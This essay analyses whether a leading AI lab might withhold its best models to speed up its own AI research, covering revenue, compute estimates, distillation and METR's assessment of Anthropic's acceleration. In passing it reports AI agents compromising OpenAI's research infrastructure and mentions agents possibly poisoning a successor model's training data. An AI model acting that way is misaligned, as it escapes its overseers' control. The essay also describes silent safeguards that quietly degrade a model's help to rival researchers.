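# When faster in-house AI research could free a leading lab from matching its rivals' public releases

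## What does a leading lab choose between when it decides whether to release a model?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. People in the field call these companies labs, although they also sell products. The leading lab at any moment is the one with the most capable model, whether or not outsiders can use it.

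When the leading lab finishes a new model, it can release it to the public or to any paying customer, or withhold it, keeping it for in-house use or for a few chosen partners even though the lab could sell it. Labs mostly release their models. They also try to match their rivals, so when one lab puts out a stronger model, another tries to release one at least as good soon afterwards.

That routine seems less likely to last now that models can help build their successors. A lab that doesn't release its best model can still use it for research, as the fictional leading lab does in the 2025 forecasting scenario AI 2027.

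### From training to release

To train a model, a lab runs thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks such as writing software. The lab ends up with a very large file, which it can copy onto as many machines as it can spare.

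A lab's own staff use a model before the public does, so the lab often has a newer model than any it has released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation and adjustment before a possible release. Its example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI took longer with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) said that model's release was months away.

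Staff use these models for work as well as testing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

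A lab's AI spending gives outsiders a hint of when its staff get a new model. On a chart of AI spending per researcher at OpenAI, the figure stayed around 150 to 165 into July 2026 and had climbed to roughly 600 by late August. The software developer Willison (2026) guesses that the climb began when employees got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. His guess fits the usual order, in which staff get a model before customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes in-house use as "upstream" of release because a company's decisions there determine which public systems come next, and when.

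### Using a model in-house is not withholding it

Policy researchers disagree about what counts as in-house use. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defined internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately dropped the exclusivity condition and counted any model a lab uses for work that shapes its own research, development or infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too. They mention that OpenAI's research team used Codex, a coding agent the company sells to the public, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases.

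The broader definition suits the release decision better. Labs routinely run copies of the same model for their researchers and their customers at the same time, so a model's usefulness in-house is not by itself a reason to withhold it. A lab that withholds a model for the sake of research must expect that selling it would take chips or people's time away from that research, or remove the advantage of having a tool that rivals lack.

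Labs can also withhold models for reasons unrelated to research speed. A lab may think a model is too easy to misuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in 2026. Or it may want to use the model to build things its customers can't. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that labs might stop selling their top models directly and sell only products built on them. The article acknowledges that this would probably wipe out a large stream of revenue, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had disavowed the idea that same week. A lab that did this would be withholding its model, but its research might not go any faster.

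### How labs earn money, and why they match their rivals

Individuals pay a subscription for an app. Programmers pay by use to connect their own software to the model through an API, an interface for programs. The lab measures that use in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Larger firms sign enterprise contracts, many of which also charge by use.

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and about 80% of it came from enterprise customers paying by use, according to the prospectus it filed that October ahead of selling shares to the public (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It had 11,900 enterprises each bringing in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

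Much of this money goes on computing power, or compute. Research compute runs experiments, training and in-house agents, while serving compute handles customers' requests. In the same six months, by Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. It has also promised its main suppliers at least $475 billion for future cloud capacity. It owes much of that however little its customers use, and many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

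Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes a market in which the lead changes hands every few months. OpenAI led until late 2025, then Google overtook it. Anthropic had moved ahead among business customers by spring, and OpenAI then closed much of the gap with GPT-5.5.

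Anthropic's sales may show how a lab's revenue suffers when its models weaken relative to its rivals'. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about two and a half times that of the first, but growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, still very high by the standards of most industries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions a data retention problem with one Anthropic model and claims that usage dips in that season. One quarter is too little evidence to separate these causes.

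Investors watch the same numbers. According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, they want to know how many customers pay, how much usage customers have committed to by contract, and whether spending per customer keeps rising. Axios relays a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue did not grow faster. Some labs face less of this pressure. Big Technology calls the AI efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX "profit-insensitive", and a lab with another business behind it can presumably miss a round of releases more easily than one that depends on selling its models.

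### What "faster research" means

The research speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. With a speedup of 2, a lab makes a year's progress in six months. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's pace was roughly double its earlier one. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

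It is easy to confuse this with researcher uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, works through an example that separates the two. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Suppose that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and that AI gives no help with the other half. A standard economic model, in which total output is the product of the two kinds of work, each raised to the power of its share of time, then gives

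researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Research also needs chips for experiments, and better-equipped researchers do not make the chips more plentiful. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. If compute stays the same,

research speedup = 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77.

So researchers who get nearly three times as much done make research progress less than twice as fast. The exact figures deserve little weight, because AI may write wordier code, some of the extra code may hardly matter, and Kwa says that colleagues disagree with the assumptions. But uplift will exceed speedup as long as experiments have to wait for chips.

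A lab's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the lab's present capability. If the nearest rival will need until June to build what the leading lab has in December, the lead is six months. The internal–public gap is the distance between the best model a lab's staff can use and the best one it has released. If staff have had a better model than customers for six weeks, the gap is six weeks.

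That gap can be measured in capability as well as in time, and it can grow in capability while staying the same in time. If a lab holds each model back for three months before release, its public models lag by three months of progress at its old pace of research. At a speedup of 2, the same delay leaves them behind by what used to be six months of progress. Outsiders can compare only released models, so they may then misjudge which lab leads and by how much.

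In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model designs and trains its successor with nobody choosing the experiments, and the successor, being better at the job, builds the next model sooner. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet", since people still choose most of the goals. Its co-founder Jack Clark nonetheless told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he sees a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan. The prospect appeals to a lab weighing a release because a small gain in research speed today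 could compound.

### The gains on each side

A lab can use a model in its own research and sell it at the same time, so only the extra speedup counts in favor of withholding it. The extra speedup is the part of the research speedup that the lab would lose by releasing the model. To use invented numbers, if a model doubles the pace of research when the lab keeps it private and multiplies the pace by 1.8 when the lab also sells it, the extra speedup is only the increase from 1.8 to 2.

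| Choice | Gain | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Revenue | Customers pay for the new model |
| Release | Market share | Customers have less reason to switch to a rival |
| Release | Investor confidence | Growing sales make it easier to raise money |
| Release | User feedback | Real use exposes faults that tests miss |
| Withhold | Computing power | Chips that would serve customers run research instead |
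| Withhold | Staff time | People who would prepare and support a product do research |
| Withhold | Secrecy | Rivals can neither use the model nor learn from it |

A lab that withholds its newest model can still sell the previous one. It loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought, though that loss grows once a rival offers something better. The lab also still gets feedback from its own staff, but a few thousand employees will not try everything that millions of customers would. After trouble with a model built for long autonomous tasks, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance.

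The gain from secrecy is the hardest to measure. AI Frontiers asks why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. Rivals with access to a stronger model can also train their own on its outputs, which is called distillation. Labs think that even information about their research is valuable to competitors. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the cuts were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

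Whether a lab gains more from releasing a model or withholding it will vary by lab and by year. It depends first on the size of the speedup. Above the break-even speedup, withholding would leave a lab further ahead than releasing. The length of the lead also matters, but its effect is less clear. A lab that is a year ahead can hold a model back while the older one it sells remains the best on the market, whereas a lab that is six weeks ahead can do so only briefly. Yet Big Technology, thinking of products more than research, argues that a long lead favours selling at a high markup and that a narrow one makes withholding tempting.

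Another factor is compute self-sufficiency, the ability to pay for and obtain computing power without selling one's best model. A lab without it would need investors to keep funding it while its rivals sold the better product. News of a large shift of compute to in-house use could also push rivals to speed up their own in-house research, Charnock and colleagues warn. Governments could also change the rules for every lab. California's SB 53 already requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from in-house use and submit summaries every quarter, though it does not require them to release any models.

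## What does keeping a model private add to research speed?

Withholding a model can speed up a lab's own research by freeing the chips that would have served customers and the people who would have prepared and supported a product.

Keeping a model private doesn't speed up the leading lab's own research, but it can lengthen the lab's lead by slowing its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading lab makes two years of progress in one year, measured at the pace of research before AI helped. Its nearest rival makes 1.8 years of progress if it can use the leader's released model, and 1.5 if it can't. The leader's lead then grows over the year by 0.2 years of progress if it releases the model and by 0.5 if it doesn't.

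### Chips that serve customers

In-house agents use chips that could otherwise serve customers, and researchers now run many agents. By mid-August 2026, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were each using more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

How much compute a lab could reclaim depends on how much its customers use. In a leaked letter, the investment fund Situational Awareness estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude, which would leave less than 30% for customers. The forum writer AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes the 70% figure from an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Spending data in Anthropic's prospectus suggests that customers' share is even smaller, since serving them took about a fifth of the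 company's combined spending on research computing and serving in the first half of 2026.

Suppose that customers do use 30%, and that the lab hands all of it to its researchers. Research compute then grows by a factor of 100/70, or about 1.43. In Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, which raises compute to the power of 0.45, that gives

extra speedup = 1.43^0.45 ≈ 1.17.

So cutting off every customer would make research about 17% faster, or about 10% faster if customers use only a fifth of the lab's chips. The formula assumes that research labour stays the same. If the lab also ran more agents on the freed chips, and they raised its research labour in the same proportion, research could be up to 43% faster.

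A lab that withholds only its newest model gains less than this, since customers keep using the older one. It still saves chips if the new model needs more computing power to run. The Economist noted in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (April 2026) that Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, then its most powerful public model. The magazine took the price as a sign that Mythos put a far heavier load on Anthropic's computers.

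But revenue from customers also pays for chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving tokens. That revenue has to cover other costs too, but a lab that turned customers away to free some chips would probably lose enough money to rent several times as many chips as it freed.

At the end of 2025, there were plenty of chips outside the labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The top labs' share may grow much larger within a few years, and Epoch AI expects that their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world produces. A lab would then find it harder to replace the chips its customers use, even if it had plenty of money.

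A lab can also ration a model instead of withholding it. In spring 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, but left their weekly limits unchanged. In an announcement that appears in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, an employee attributed the change to growing demand. Measures like this spread out usage, so a lab needs fewer chips for its busiest hours.

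Lambert (2026), in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, predicts that labs will sell more selectively, delaying API access to their best models to protect their supply of tokens, avoid distillation and concentrate on higher-margin uses. He expects this to become clear over five to ten years. He also thinks that people who rely on coding agents will always pay more for the best model, which makes it expensive for a lab to stop selling its best models entirely.

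### OpenAI's chips in July and August 2026

Freed chips help only if researchers can use them. OpenAI published some evidence on this after security problems forced it to restrict its research.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down its container service for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Containers are isolated software environments where a model can run code as it trains. OpenAI then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, used far less compute while teams reworked their methods. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

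On August 7, preliminary evidence emerged that one of OpenAI's models, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI then allowed staff to run Astra only in research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

From these percentages one can work out how large the Astra work had been. If Astra-class models had *A* chips and other models had *B*, then

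0.172 × *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that compute is "valuable and flexible" and will naturally move to other research when the company restricts one use of it. Its researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which supports the idea that a lab would find work for any chips it took back from customers.

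However, the figures don't cover such a move, because they include only training and experiments that use reinforcement learning. The chips went from one kind of research to another. Chips that serve customers may be harder to shift, because a lab needs enough of them for busy hours and may serve some customers through outside cloud companies. The figures also measure chips rather than research progress. OpenAI's researchers had presumably given Astra those chips because they thought the work more valuable than whatever replaced it.

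Outsiders may eventually get better evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing how it divides its compute, one of the three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If the company moved chips from customers to research, later figures might show it.

### The work of preparing a release

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, describes a good deal of "schlep", or tedious work, between finishing a model and selling it. Staff have to build classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests), design the customer interface, arrange secure deployments with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. They also train the model further for general uses. Claude doesn't need to be good at designing PowerPoint slides or making animated videos to help Anthropic build its next model,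 but customers may want both.

None of the labs has published how much research time this takes. If, for illustration, it took a tenth of a lab's research labour, getting that labour back would multiply the labour available for other research by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Greenblatt's formula raises labour to the power of 0.55, so research would go about 6% faster. If the lab also moved every chip its customers use to research, the total gain would be about 24%, on the higher estimate of customers' share of chips, but the lab would have to stop selling altogether.

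Safety work can take up much of the preparation for a public release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes how the company gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations after first suspecting that Astra might be dangerous. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level of risk, and it needed stronger safeguards.

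A lab can avoid launch work by not releasing a model. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a model intended only for internal use that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that this improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Whatever Anthropic's motive, its researchers get a better tool without anyone having to turn it into a product.

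Keeping a model private saves less work for a careful lab than for a careless one. Patel argues that a lab has to solve all the problems of a safe public release before it can trust a model to build its successor. If the lab's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch agents poisoning the next model's training data either. A lab that accepts this argument avoids the work on slides, screens and contracts but still has to do most of the safety work. A lab that ignores it can skip that safety work too, but at greater risk.

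Events in 2026 suggest that in-house use still requires at least some of the safety work. OpenAI's August restrictions slowed its researchers' work with Astra. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

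Releasing a model takes a lab's time, but it also gives the lab data on how people use the model. Anthropic, for example, studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Few outsiders have comparable data because, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges, a handful of labs hold most of the data on how people use AI. Customers' coding sessions may well help a lab build better research agents, but the lab would probably learn less about research from customers who use the model to make slides.

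It is less clear that public use would reveal whether a model can safely build its successor. AdamYedidia, who found most of Patel's essay very convincing, doubts that a trouble-free period on the market would be strong evidence that it can. A model could behave well with customers and still cause trouble in a data centre, where it has different tools and a different job.

### What rivals can take from a released model

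To distill a model, a rival sends it large numbers of questions and tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. According to the announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

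MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A released model may therefore start helping rivals almost at once. According to The Economist, the surest way to stop distillers is to deny them access.

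A lab can make distillation harder and still sell the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would have reduced the 16 million exchanges of the earlier campaigns to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. But a rival's model may not lose capability in proportion to the lost data, especially if the rival picks its questions well. Distillers may also find ways around the new defences.

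Labs can also hide the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is useful training data. OpenAI, for example, doesn't show customers the full version. Hiding it isn't a complete defence, since Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

How much distillation threatens the leading lab depends on which rivals do it. A lab far behind can save much of the time and cost of catching up, but one only weeks behind has less to gain because its own model is already nearly as good. Copying a model's answers doesn't by itself take a rival beyond that model. Since the lead is measured against the nearest rival, distillation may bring the followers closer to one another without shortening the lead much. The danger is greater if a rival with plenty of chips and good ideas of its own builds on the copied skills.

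Rivals can also use a released model as a tool, for example to write code for their own experiments. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026, it released its Fable 5 model with safeguards that make the model less effective at such work without telling the user. Anthropic said the methods include altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal signals (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

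Patel suggests a more open method, in which released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research. Either method would let a lab earn money from a model while keeping some of its research value to itself. But AI researchers spend much of their time on ordinary programming, such as fixing crashes and moving data. Anthropic's safeguards don't affect the vast majority of coding work, as must be the case if programmers are to keep paying for the model. A rival's staff could presumably still use Fable 5 for much of this work.

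The nearest rivals have the least need for the leader's model. *Model access for third parties* assumes that the trailing lab has models of its own, and a lab a few weeks behind can use its own agents instead. In the invented example at the start of this section, the rival went from 1.5 to 1.8 by using the leader's model, but the true difference might be much smaller for a close rival.

### What a release gives away

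A release can show rivals that a certain skill is achievable, even if they never use the model, and they may then put more chips and people into the same kind of research. A release also draws government and public attention to the model.

Government action can quickly interrupt a public release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to a notice that Willison reproduces. Patel also expects public hostility. He thinks AI will be able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish in a year or two, and that labs may then fear a backlash every time they release a model. They may expect less trouble if they improve their models privately.

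A model can still make the news without being on the market. In April 2026, only selected companies could use Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's announcement led the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, to summon the biggest American banks to discuss the risks, The Economist reported. According to Mills, unreleased models were also behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

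Labs also publicise what their private models can do. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with a research version of Claude that the public can't use. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Rivals could see from those results that such proofs were possible. A lab that wanted to hide its progress would have to give up announcements like these, which would make it less attractive to investors and new staff.

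Rivals may match a private model without any hint from the leader. People who know about the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. If both are advancing in private, neither needs the other's latest release to make progress.

### Why the balance might shift as research speeds up

Patel expects the gap between private and public models to widen. He argues that the drawbacks of release will grow sharply for the leading lab while the benefits shrink, so labs that follow their own incentives will stop releasing anything close to their best models.

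Patel first argues that a team that spends a month preparing a launch gives up more progress when research is moving quickly. The same delay in release also leaves customers further behind in capability, and he suspects that delays will get longer. The risk of a public or government reaction would also grow, because each new model could do more people's jobs.

On the other side, he thinks a lab would make far more money in the long run by being the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, than by selling a little more of today's models. In the passage that AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites the leaked letter's estimate that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. He calls the leading labs "RSI companies that happen to be serving users on the way", where RSI stands for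 recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's prospectus gives him some support, since Mowshowitz reads it as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve RSI.

The compute estimates also weaken his argument. If research already takes more than 70% of Anthropic's chips, there isn't much left to take from customers. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting customers off speeds up research by 17% if they use 30% of the chips, but only by about 5% if they use 10%.

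The cost of preparing a launch may also rise less steadily than Patel suggests. Agents that can write research code can also write much of a product's code, so a launch may need fewer people. Lawyers, cloud partners and regulators will probably be slower to change.

OpenAI makes the opposite case about the benefits in *The work now within reach*, published alongside GPT-6 Astra. The company describes its research, its reach among customers and its control over computing as advantages that "compound". Better models open up new work, and cheaper computing lets more customers afford it. OpenAI was promoting a product, but its reasoning is plausible as long as revenue from customers pays for more chips than serving those customers uses up. Patel's prediction depends on the labs reaching a point where they no longer need that revenue, and he says only that such a time will come.

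Patel proposes barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. But a growing gap would not prove him right about the labs' motives. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house because they may be too dangerous to release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). From outside, a lab that holds back a model for safety but keeps using it for research would look much like one that wants to get ahead.

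## How much faster has AI made research inside the leading labs?

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and AI probably accounted for most of the change, according to an assessment METR published on November 5. The margin of error is wide, and most of the key evidence is secret. OpenAI's published figures measure how much its researchers use AI, not how fast its models improve.

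### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

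METR still learned from the records when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders don't know. Public charts date each model by its release, but staff can start using a model for research as soon as they get it. The internal dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The method estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is from the same results, so a model can get a score without taking every test. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

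Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum writer dprkay (2026) puts the newer trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which would put the older one at about 15. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the real uncertainty is wider. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Such an index also has no natural unit, so comparing a five-point gain at the top of the scale with one lower down requires an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

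Adding models from every other developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the pooled figure would be a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. Which explanation is right matters because the case for a dramatic change in research speed is much weaker at 1.4.

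### A jump or a faster trend?

Mythos Preview scored far above the models before it. If that was a one-time jump and Anthropic then returned to its old pace, a trend line through the later scores would still look steep for a while. A lab could not expect such a jump every year, so one jump would be a bad basis for deciding to keep models in-house.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper climb after Mythos Preview. Adding them also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for an earlier Anthropic model.

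A mixture of the two is also possible. When dprkay redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fitted the scores quite well. This is one reader's refit of a handful of points, but it shows that the same scores can be consistent with a lasting acceleration noticeably smaller than 1.9.

Based on the index and evidence they couldn't publish, most of METR's team judged that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the rate of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

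The true figure could be lower for several reasons. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Its models now solve nearly everything on many of its benchmarks, so those benchmarks no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Benchmarks also need answers that a program or another model can grade, whereas much research consists of deciding what to try. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to such "messy" tasks.

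The true figure could also be higher, because a speedup shows up late in benchmarks. In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) called acceleration in capabilities an inherently lagging measure, since nobody can observe it until a finished model has the capabilities. The models Anthropic's staff had in October 2026 came from research they had done with older tools.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

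A lab can speed up without help from AI, by hiring people, buying chips or having a run of good ideas. For October 2026, METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain.

The research speedup includes only the part that AI caused. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it was making one extra year of progress, at the old pace, in every calendar year. AI would account for 80% of that extra year, which gives

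research speedup = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.

With the same 80% share, an overall pace of 1.3 would mean a research speedup of 1.24, and a pace of 3 would mean 2.6. All of these figures are relative to a period when Anthropic's staff already had some AI help, so the speedup over having no AI would be somewhat larger.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Compute growth had also contributed to the earlier pace, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had sped up. Other causes are harder to exclude, and METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest reason for the speedup, and that the staff as a whole had no agreed view on AI's share.

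One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that staff now test far more ideas. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" that this might soon change. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

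### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment without METR's consent. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. So readers can examine the index-based argument, which METR considers weaker, but not most of the argument that persuaded the team. METR said the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

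Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to pin down. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercial secrets that rivals could use to speed up their own research. A lab might withhold a model for the same reason.

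METR also disclosed some weaknesses in its position. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

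### Anthropic's lower public estimate in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic's public estimate was more modest. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR read a private version of the report in which Anthropic sounded less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's main indicators. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

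A doubling in the rate of progress matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI that automates research rather than more compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

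In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. The estimates are far too rough to tell 1.97 from 2, so readers learn very little when a company reports only whether it has crossed the threshold.

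METR had been harsher about Anthropic's February report, finding in a May review that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected to a staff survey Anthropic had relied on because of its sample size, its coarse question and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of research speeding up substantially before AI automated all of it. By November, METR believed something like this was happening.

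### OpenAI's agents

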